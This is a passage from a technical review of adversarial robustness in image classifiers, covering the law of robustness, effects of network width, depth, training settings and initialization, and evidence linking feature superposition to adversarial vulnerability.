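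The proof starts with a single function, fixed before anyone draws the data. Suppose the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. By isoperimetry, a smooth function can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of the two outputs must be rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/Lip²). To fit all n points, the function has to produce the rare output about n/2 times, and the probability of that is about exp(−nd/Lip²), ignoring constants. A network with p adjustable parameters can represent many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves only about exp(p) of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

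$$\exp\!\big(p-nd/\mathrm{Lip}^2\big),$$

which is tiny unless Lip² is at least about nd/p.

This bound is nearly tight for idealized data. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so a function can put a smooth bump of the right height on each training point. Such a function takes n(d + 1) parameters to store the points and labels, and its Lipschitz constant is of order one.

In a two-layer network of width m, the parameter count is roughly md, so the bound becomes √(n/m). *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this version, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and similar activations with weights of any size. The proof depends on the number of distinct flat surfaces where the network's slope changes. Duplicate units share a surface, so width helps only if the extra units add new surfaces. With three layers, some limit on the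 weights is necessary, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with huge weights that violate the law of robustness.

### What the numbers mean for real images

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. The bound is then of order √100 = 10 for a network with 470,000 parameters and of order 1 for one with 47 million.

The law is informative about how the bound changes with p, n and d, but these figures aren't literal minimum values. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. With 470,000 parameters, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 0.01 at best. That is too low to be useful, because any function that outputs +1 and −1 at two points no more than 2 apart has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

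Peter also shows that the law holds under a weaker condition than isoperimetry, which allows outputs far from the average to be more common. But the full bound then holds only if the network isn't too large compared with the number of examples. For larger networks the bound weakens, reaching order one at about n√d parameters instead of nd, which for MNIST would be 1.7 million instead of 47 million.

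Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150. This gives an nd of about 1 to 10 million, not far from the observed range.

They call the comparison highly speculative, and it is weak evidence for the law. The effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the experiment measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images, while the law relates training error to ℓ2 smoothness. The law also applies only to networks that fit the data, and the smallest networks did not, since they predicted one class for every image.

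The same reasoning led Bubeck and Sellke to suggest that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the adversarially trained networks of the time had at most about a billion. Their estimate assumes an effective dimension of roughly a thousand or more. They also cite a study in which the estimated dimension is about 40, which with 14 million images would require only 560 million parameters.

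### A version for classifiers

The law of robustness concerns how closely a network's outputs match numerical labels, which fixes the scale of the outputs. A classifier's prediction depends only on the order of its scores, so scaling up all the scores increases their Lipschitz constant without making the classifier less robust.

*The Price of Robustness* avoids this problem by using class stability, S(f), which is the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Its main law covers a finite set of two-class classifiers, with p defined as the logarithm of their number and at least as large as n. It assumes isoperimetry and some mild conditions on the classifiers. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on new data. If a classifier's training error is below R* by η, then with high probability

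$$S(f)<\max\!\left\{\frac{3K}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\eta}}\right\},$$

where K is a fixed constant. When the first term is the larger one, the limit on average distance grows as √(p/nd). It is of order 0.1 for an MNIST network with 470,000 parameters and of order 1 at 47 million.

When weights can take any real value, class stability is too weak for the proof. In the classifier that takes the sign of w·tanh(x), changing w from 0.0001 to −0.0001 flips every answer, although each version has only one boundary point. Von Berg and colleagues instead limit the average of the score's size divided by its Lipschitz constant. A score of 2 with a Lipschitz constant of 10 puts the boundary at least 0.2 away, and rescaling the score doesn't change the ratio. The finite version still covers networks as computers store them, because 32-bit weights allow at most 2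 to the power 32p networks. This raises the limit by a factor of about 4.7.

### Why a large network can still be fragile

Both laws show that a small network can't be smooth if it fits the noise, but neither shows that training a large one will find a smooth solution.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal d-dimensional inputs of length √d. A network with at least one unit per example can classify the data so that changing any answer takes a perturbation of order √d. But when a network is trained with very small gradient steps on about d examples, a perturbation whose length doesn't grow with d can change its answer on every training example. These perturbations all lie along the same direction, which is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones.

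This happens at any width, and in their experiments the required perturbation size didn't change with width. The theorem covers only datasets that are small relative to d, or larger ones with few examples exactly at the margin, but the same direction also worked in experiments with many more examples than dimensions.

Whether training produces a robust network depends on the activation function. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that, for clustered data, even very large two-layer ReLU networks classify new inputs well but remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that replacing ReLU with a polynomial version makes training produce a robust network.

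Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, found the same kind of split between two simpler models. They measured sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient. In a random features model, which trains only the last layer of a two-layer network, sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n for many common activations, however wide the network is. In a kernel model with a symmetric activation such as x², about nd parameters are enough for sensitivity to reach the minimum the law allows.

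For training length, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one input, two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Once both examples are correctly classified, the boundary's position is

$$x^*(t)=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where w and b are the units' weights and biases. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like log t. The distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks only as 1/log t, the same slow rate as in the linear model of Das and colleagues. The theorem supports a slow gain in robustness with longer training, but not the late jump that Humayun and colleagues reported. In the settings of Vardi and colleagues, longer training brings the network closer to a fragile solution instead.

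### Lazy training

Several theoretical results about width and depth assume lazy training, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear function of them. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traced this behaviour to the scale of the model's outputs.

A model with one weight shows the effect of scaling up the output. Suppose the output is α(w² − 1), and training starts at w = 1 and has to raise the output from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the weight must reach 1.41, and the slope of w² rises by 41% on the way. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5%, so the model is nearly linear throughout training.

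Wide networks often train lazily because many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in output. But this depends on how the outputs scale with width. A two-layer network with m hidden units becomes lazy as m grows if it divides the sum of its units by √m, but not necessarily if it divides by m. Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks for image recognition perform worse when forced to train lazily, so theorems about lazy networks may not describe the networks people use.

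### Width, depth and the starting weights

Zhu and colleagues used lazy training to study average robustness, which concerns random changes to the input instead of attacks. Their measure is

$$\mathcal{P}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}(x-\hat{x})\big\|_2,$$

where x̂ is a random point within ℓ2 distance ε of x. The average is over inputs, random changes and starting weights. They call this quantity perturbation stability, but a larger value means a less robust network, the reverse of how Wu and colleagues use the term.

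Their bounds apply to fully connected ReLU networks with H layers of weights, width m, d inputs and o outputs. With

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3},$$

the upper bounds on 𝒫/ε, up to constants, are as follows. The three initializations differ in the variance of the starting weights.

| Initialization | Variance of hidden-layer weights | Upper bound on 𝒫/ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/m | (A + √(o/d)) × (√2/2)^(H−2) |
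| He | 2/m | A + √(o/d) |
| NTK (neural tangent kernel) | 2/m, with different first and last layers from He | (A + √(o/d)) × √(d/o) |

Width affects the bound only through A. In narrow networks, the square root dominates and the bound rises with width. In wide ones, the exponential dominates and A shrinks to almost nothing. Extra width therefore first hurts, then helps, then makes no difference. Taken literally, the formula puts the turning point at m = H³/2, or 500 units for ten layers. The kernel bound of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, kept growing with width.

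Greater depth should make a He-initialized network less robust. With 784 inputs, ten outputs and 1,024 units per layer, the bound rises from about 0.11 at four layers to about 13 at ten. Under LeCun initialization, the bound has an extra factor that halves with every two added layers, so the bound eventually falls with depth.

This predicted benefit may not be real robustness. Each ReLU layer removes about half of the squared signal, and LeCun's smaller weights don't compensate. At the start of training, a ten-layer network's outputs and sensitivity are therefore both about 32 times smaller than under He initialization. But shrinking the outputs doesn't move the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks with these weights are hard to train.

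They tested the bounds by training fully connected networks on MNIST for 50 epochs, with two to ten layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. At every depth, sensitivity rose and then fell as the networks widened. It increased with depth under He initialization and decreased under LeCun initialization. The trends match the theory, but the experiments used the same measure as the theorem, so they don't show what an attacker could do.

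For two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, Zhu and colleagues prove that sensitivity falls with width early in training. But the theorem also requires the starting weights to shrink as the network widens, at least as fast as width to the power −1.5, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width. Even under ordinary He initialization, the weights of their wider networks changed proportionally less during training, so a width sweep with a standard initialization can also change how lazy the training is.

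### Average and worst-case robustness

Bombari and colleagues object that Zhu and colleagues measure a weaker property than adversarial robustness because they average over random changes to the input. For a linear function of 784 inputs, a random change of size ε shifts the output on average only about 1/35 as much as the worst change of the same size. A network can therefore be very stable on average and still be easy to attack.

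If the networks in a sweep have a single output and the changes to the input are tiny, the ratio between the two measures depends only on the number of inputs, so both measures rank the networks in the same order. The rankings can differ when ε is large enough for the gradient to change between the original input and the perturbed one, as it often is in real attacks.

Averaging the gradient over inputs can also hide a lack of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared gradient by being steep in thin regions and flat elsewhere. On a high-dimensional sphere, most points lie close to any flat sheet through the centre, so a few steep sheets can pass near most inputs without containing them. The gradient at a typical input is then almost zero, but a short move still changes the function's output.

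The Lipschitz constant has the opposite weakness, because a single steep spot that no image comes near makes it large without lowering robust accuracy. Class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, is closer to what sweeps measure, because it lets the attacker choose the change but averages over real inputs. It also limits robust accuracy. If the average distance is 0.1, at most 10% of inputs can be 1 or more away from the boundary.

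### Size and performance on new data

A large network that fits noisy labels smoothly can still do badly on new images. In More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, the robust generalization gap is the squared loss under attack on new data minus the same loss on training data. For any function with training error R̂ and attacks of ℓ2 size ε, they prove that

$$\text{gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat{R}}+\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon\big)^2$$

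as long as the expression in brackets is smaller than σ. If 5% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, σ² is 0.19. A function that fits them all and has Lip(f) × ε = 0.1 has a gap of at least 0.18. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so a larger network can't remove this gap while it keeps fitting the noise.

Their general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on network size either. For n examples in d dimensions, it has order n^(1/d), the same as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which dropped the assumption about the inputs. For MNIST, with 60,000 examples and 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound explains almost nothing about that dataset.

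Some older theory suggested that larger networks should overfit more under attack, because the bounds on their ability to fit random noise grew with width and depth. *Concave Certificates* bounds how much attacks increase this ability, and its bound doesn't depend on width or depth. This removes one theoretical reason to expect larger networks to do worse under attack, but it doesn't show that they do better.

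Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) do predict a benefit in *Bigger Is Safer*, but under a different threat model. They study a one-layer linear attention model that learns a regression task from examples in its prompt, while an adversary shifts the distribution of tasks. The shift that the model is guaranteed to tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of the attention head's dimension. This result doesn't carry over to small changes in an image's pixels.

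### Comparing the predictions with the sweeps

The table shows what each result predicts when one setting changes and the rest stay fixed. In the first row, most of the weights lie between hidden layers.

| Result | Wider network | Deeper network | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of robustness | Doubling width halves the minimum Lipschitz constant | Doubling depth divides it by about 1.4 | Applies once the network fits below the noise level |
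| Shmalo, two layers | Doubling the number of distinct units divides it by about 1.4 | Not covered | Applies once the network fits below the noise level |
| Vardi and colleagues, two layers | No change | Not covered | Approaches a fragile network |
| Zhu and colleagues, lazy training | Worse, then better, then flat | Worse under He and NTK, better under LeCun | Not covered |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues, two units | Not covered | Not covered | Slow gain, proportional to 1/log t |

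On CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so the law's bound is of order 2 for a WRN-28-10 and of order 1 for a WRN-28-20. In Rice and colleagues' runs, the narrower network lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, and the wider one lost 7.0. This fits the law, because fitting noise should reduce smoothness more in a small network, but one pair of networks is weak evidence. Bubeck and Sellke also cite Rice and colleagues' early stopping as a way to avoid the law's bound, because a network doesn't have to be large to be smooth if its training stops at the noise level.

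The law can't explain differences between networks of equal size. Bubeck and Sellke's first bound for deep networks falls to √(nd/(Hp)) for H layers, but this apparent advantage of depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays within reasonable limits. Huang, Wang and colleagues found differences of about six points among networks with roughly 20 million parameters, although the law's bound is nearly the same for all of them.

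The stopping rule is the more likely cause of the early dip in von Berg and colleagues' MNIST networks with eight hidden layers, because the dip disappeared when training length was equal. Zhu and colleagues' formula could also account for the dip, since it puts the turning point for that depth at about 365 units. The formula also predicts that depth hurts robustness under He initialization, whereas adversarially trained residual networks gained from depth, although the theorem's assumptions don't cover those networks.

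The law and the other explanations for a benefit of width make different predictions about label noise. If a network fits every label exactly, the bound becomes σ√(nd/p). Raising the share of randomly flipped labels from 1% to 10% triples σ, so the law predicts that small networks will lose much more smoothness on the noisier data. Zhu and colleagues' bounds contain no noise term, so they predict the same width trend at both noise levels.

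## Do other settings or properties explain robustness better?

Some settings change measured robustness far more than width or depth does. A lower learning rate can raise robust accuracy by more than 60 percentage points under one kind of attack, but it lowers robust accuracy under another, so learning rate isn't a general explanation. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is a more promising candidate. In toy models, more superposition makes a network easier to attack even when its width stays the same. The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker and partly contradictory.

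### Optimizer settings

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) tested four settings of standard training: the learning rate, weight decay, momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next) and batch size. It started from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changed one setting at a time, and averaged three runs for each value.

| Setting | Default | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
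| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.4 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.99 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 to 2,048 |

Zimmer and Karame used two attacks at ε = 8/255, neither of which needs the target network's gradients. The transfer attack builds adversarial examples on ten other networks, called surrogates, and then tries them on the target. The query attack, Square Attack from AutoAttack, uses the target's outputs, with a limit of 500 queries per image.

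Lowering the learning rate helped against the transfer attack and hurt against the query attack. These are some of the results for a single network, in percent:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.004 | 92 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.08 | 95 | 0 | 29 |
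| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

Zimmer and Karame summarize these effects as gains of "up to 64%" and "up to 28%". These are percentage-point differences between the best and worst learning rates for an ensemble that averages the outputs of three networks, each trained on a separate part of the data. The ensemble's robust accuracy rose from 2% to 66% under the transfer attack as the learning rate fell, and from 20% to 48% under the query attack as the learning rate rose. For a single network, the largest differences were 49 and 16 points.

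Both sets of figures are only upper bounds on true robust accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.08, the transfer attack fooled the network on almost every image, so true robust accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy was 29% under the query attack because 500 queries, a tenth of what AutoAttack gives Square Attack, often weren't enough to find an adversarial example that existed. A higher learning rate therefore made adversarial examples harder to find with the query attack without making the network robust.

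The gain against the transfer attack has a similar weakness. All the surrogates used the default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, so lowering the target's learning rate also made it less like the surrogates. Zimmer and Karame measured the cosine similarity between the target's loss gradient and that of a network trained at 0.1. It was typically about 0.25 at high learning rates and close to zero at the lowest ones. An attacker who trained surrogates at a low learning rate might do much better. A fairer sweep would retrain the surrogates at each learning rate to separate real robustness from a mismatch between the networks.

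### The smoothness explanation

Zimmer and Karame explain both trends by how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. They find that a low learning rate leads to more curvature. For the query attack, they cite a lower bound on the size of a successful change δ:

$$\|\delta\|\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

Here c is how much the loss must rise before the network makes a mistake, g is the loss gradient at the image, and σ is the curvature. If c is 0.1 and the gradient has length 1, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.08 when σ is 1 and at least 0.02 when σ is 4. The lower bound falls as curvature grows, but this doesn't prove that smaller successful changes exist.

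Their argument about transfer attacks is less convincing. They derive an upper limit on how often an attack transfers, and the target's contribution to it is

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\sigma\varepsilon^2},$$

where ξ is the target's average loss, L_min is the smallest loss for any wrong label, B limits the length of the gradient, and S is the similarity between the two networks' gradients. Lower similarity makes the denominator larger and the limit smaller, as they say. But more curvature makes the denominator smaller and the limit larger, which is the opposite of their claim. The formula therefore supports their explanation only if gradient similarity falls enough to outweigh the extra curvature. The measured fall in similarity is better evidence than the bound.

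### How to compare one setting with another

Against the transfer attack, less weight decay and larger batches also helped, but momentum had almost no effect on networks trained on all the data, whose robust accuracy never exceeded 4% in the momentum sweep. Momentum could still matter, because its sweep covered a much narrower range of effective step sizes than the learning-rate sweep. Momentum μ multiplies the long-run size of the updates by about 1/(1 − μ), which is 5 at 0.8 and 100 at 0.99, so the momentum sweep changed the effective step size by a factor of 20, compared with 4,000 for the learning-rate sweep. Comparisons with width have the same problem, since few width sweeps cover even a hundredfold range.

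Training length also varied because Zimmer and Karame used early stopping. Training took 41 epochs on average with their final recommended settings, compared with 186 with the defaults. Part of the apparent effect of the optimizer could therefore come from stopping at a different stage of training.

They found the recommended settings by searching 100 combinations of the four hyperparameters for good results against both attacks. The best network had 87% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. In the learning-rate sweep, networks with nearly 50% robust accuracy under the transfer attack had at most 15% under the query attack. The conflict between the attacks is therefore weaker when all four settings can change together, which a sweep of one setting at a time can't show. Adversarial training was still much better, with robust accuracies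 of about 69% and 68% at almost the same clean accuracy.

The learning-rate trend also appeared on ImageNet. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% and lowered it under the query attack from 34% to 12%. It also reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

Zimmer and Karame write that architecture has "only minimal impact on robustness", citing their earlier paper with Andreina on transfer attacks against distributed models. Their own results contradict this as a general claim. They compared ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2, a smaller design for mobile devices, in ensembles of five networks trained on separate data with different mixes of classes. At a learning rate of 0.004, robust accuracy under the transfer attack was 68% for ResNet-18 and 64% for MobileNetV2. At the default rate of 0.1, the figures were 47% and 12%. The apparent effect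 of architecture can thus depend on the learning rate.

### Two sweeps from 2019

An older sweep found that width and depth mattered less than some other design choices. In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) started from LeNet, a small convolutional network, and changed one setting at a time on MNIST. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to measure the ℓ2 distance a typical image of each digit had to move before the network classified it as each of the other nine digits.

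To measure chance variation, they trained the basic network 100 times. The average distance was 2.28, with a standard deviation of 0.03. They called an effect low if it was three to five standard deviations, or about 0.09 to 0.15, and high if it was more than seven.

| Change | Average distance | Rated effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic network) | 2.28 | |
| Switching off 50% of the input pixels at random during training | 2.63 | High |
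| Moving the filters two pixels at a time instead of one | 1.60 | High |
| Pooling over 6 × 6 regions instead of 2 × 2 | 1.84 | High |
| RMSprop optimizer instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.98 | High |
| Number of hidden units or filters | Not given here | Low |
| Number of fully connected layers | Not given here | None |

Width had a small but measurable effect and depth had none distinguishable from chance, at least over the values Burkard and Lagesse tried. But the settings aren't fully separate, because larger strides and pooling regions also shrink the maps that the convolutional layers pass on, and with them the number of weights in the next layer. Burkard and Lagesse also used only ten images and excluded any network that stayed below 98% clean accuracy. They write in one summary that smaller filters increase the distance, but in their measurements it rose from 2.05 with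 2 × 2 filters to 2.26 with 6 × 6 ones.

They then combined the best value of each setting in one network, but the individual gains didn't accumulate. The network's average distance was 2.58, about the same as the 2.57 they got by switching off 40% of the input pixels and changing nothing else.

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, varied two settings of adversarial training, the training ε (five values) and the share of adversarial examples in each batch (ten values). They trained each of the 50 combinations ten times for both a LeNet on MNIST and a 32-layer residual network on SVHN, then tested every network with PGD at one fixed ε per dataset.

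The best share of adversarial training examples and the best ε differed greatly between MNIST and SVHN. In a finer search on MNIST, the most robust network trained with 86% adversarial examples at ε = 0.49 and reached 93.4% robust accuracy. On SVHN, the most robust network trained with 48% at ε = 0.049 and reached 40.0%, but its clean accuracy fell to 70.9%. Another SVHN network, trained with 22% adversarial examples and a smaller ε, kept 85.6% clean accuracy and was almost as robust, at 38.3%.

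Robust accuracy fell sharply when the share of adversarial examples and ε were both high. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their networks, and point out that other researchers had trained a wider residual network on SVHN with adversarial examples alone. If they are right, the best strength of adversarial training depends on width, as the best λ does for TRADES, and a sweep would need to vary both width and training strength to rank them.

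### Superposition in a toy model

Hyperparameters are things a researcher sets, but superposition is a property that a network acquires in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n features, such as "has fur" or "has a window" in an idealized image classifier. The network squeezes them into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

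$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If features are usually present, a network with five features and two dimensions keeps the two most important features and drops the rest. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network stores all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and the ReLU removes small errors.

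An attacker can activate many features at once. In the pentagon, the first feature's overlaps with all five features, including itself, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Changing only the first feature by 1 changes its recovered value by 1. Spreading a change of the same length over all five features, in proportion to their overlaps, changes that value by 1.58, the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. (This ignores the ReLU step and the limits on the inputs.) The square of 1.58 is 2.5, the number of features per dimension. The same relationship holds whenever n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, so the squared error an attacker can cause in one feature grows as n/m.

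Elhage and colleagues tested this by varying feature sparsity (how often features were absent) while keeping n and m fixed. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks rose more than threefold, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because most of the ReLU units were off, and this gradient masking could have hidden the trend. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly and used the most damaging one.

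"Toy Models of Superposition" makes no guess about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it. But the idea does explain why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. If a network has to give up superposition to become robust, it can represent fewer features. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it entirely required attacks 80% as large as the input.

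### Changing the proposed cause

If width affects robustness, a width sweep can't show whether superposition is the reason. Widening a network gives its features more room, but it also adds parameters, often raises clean accuracy, and can change how much the weights move during training. Changing superposition at a fixed width tests whether superposition matters by itself, and changing width at a fixed level of superposition then tests whether width has any other effect.

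In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) did the first kind of experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained networks at 30 levels of sparsity and attacked them with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they used the attack from Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

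Changing sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make networks look more robust, because fewer ReLU units are active and can transmit an attack. If so, their results understate the effect of superposition.

They also tested the reverse direction by training new networks on equal parts clean and adversarial examples. At the same sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair they examined closely, adversarial training roughly halved the average overlap between features. But these networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so that number alone doesn't determine robustness, even in the toy model. This may be because some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

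### Separating superposition from width

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a similar network as a classifier. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes. The correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers can recompute it after an attack. The network must pass all the evidence through m dimensions, so k/m measures the pressure towards superposition.

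Because the network is linear, they could work out the best ℓ2 attack exactly. To push an input from class j to class i, the attacker should change it in the direction

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_i-w_j),$$

where W_e maps the input to the m dimensions and w_i and w_j are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. The formula tells the attacker to change the evidence for unrelated classes too, if their directions overlap with w_i − w_j. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, compared with about zero for random changes.

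They then varied both the number of classes per dimension and the width m. An independent replication in 2026 repeated the experiment with longer training and a more thorough PGD attack, using random starts and restarts that the paper describes but the released code lacked. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | m = 2, original | m = 5, original | m = 2, replication | m = 5, replication |
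|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 100 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 33.5 | 18.7 | 30.1 |

At either width, robust accuracy fell steeply as the network had to fit more classes into each dimension. Width can't explain the fall in either experiment, because m stayed the same. But more classes also make the task harder and give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, so part of the fall may not be due to superposition. The feature sparsity experiments don't have this problem, because the number of features stays the same.

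It is less clear whether width helps at a fixed k/m. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that it does, and their wider network was ahead in three of the four rows. In the replication, the wider network was clearly ahead only in the last row and was nine points behind in the second row. The stronger attack probably explains some of the difference, since it lowered the wider network's figures in every row except the first.

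Width had a large effect when superposition was free to change. In the original experiment, robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes and two dimensions, and 87.2% with ten classes and five dimensions, even though the second task has more classes. In the replication, the corresponding figures were 18.7% and 70.5%. Most of the benefit of width in this toy model seems to come from reducing superposition, but a sweep of width alone would have shown only the benefit.

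The replication also suggests that longer training made its two-dimensional networks more robust than the original ones. It trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. With three classes per dimension, robust accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 31.0% in the original.

The same toy model shows why transfer attacks can be misleading. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random seeds and tested attacks made on one against the other. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. A network can therefore resist attacks built on another model just because its features are arranged differently. This may also partly explain why low learning rates helped in Zimmer and Karame's experiments.

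### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can yet count the true features in a large image classifier, so tests on these models have to be indirect. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the changed pixels pushed the image towards each class. They compared these measurements with predictions based on the overlaps between class directions in the narrow layer, leaving out the original class and the class the attack produced.

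On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between class overlap and the form of the attacks was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Overlap therefore predicts the form of the attacks well when the layer has few dimensions. The correlation doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 network also had much lower clean accuracy than the ten-dimensional one (58.7% against 89.3%). In ResNet-50 networks, where clean accuracy was more stable, class overlap still grew as the layer narrowed.

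Weight decay had a similar effect without any narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the final 384-dimensional representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a layer's width can be a poor guide to how many dimensions its features have available, and two networks of equal width may differ in superposition because of their weight decay. The researchers describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, since an attacker will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

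Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of published ResNet-18s that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, which serve as estimates of the network's features. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training removes detail from the activations, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlapped less.

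Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more dictionary entries than clean ones. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many interfering features. It could also happen because the attacks push the network into unfamiliar activations that the dictionary describes poorly. They acknowledge that no method exists for changing superposition directly in a real network, so they could test whether robustness affects superposition but not whether superposition affects robustness.

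### When adversarial training adds features

The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the network used them. If p_i is the share of total activation that goes to feature i, the effective number of features is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

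F is 4 when four features have equal shares, but only about 1.2 when one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, where the true value is known, the correlation between the measure and the true value was 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised the number of effective features in a network while making it more robust. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently lower that number. The number rose when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and fell when the task was hard or capacity was limited. This pattern held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

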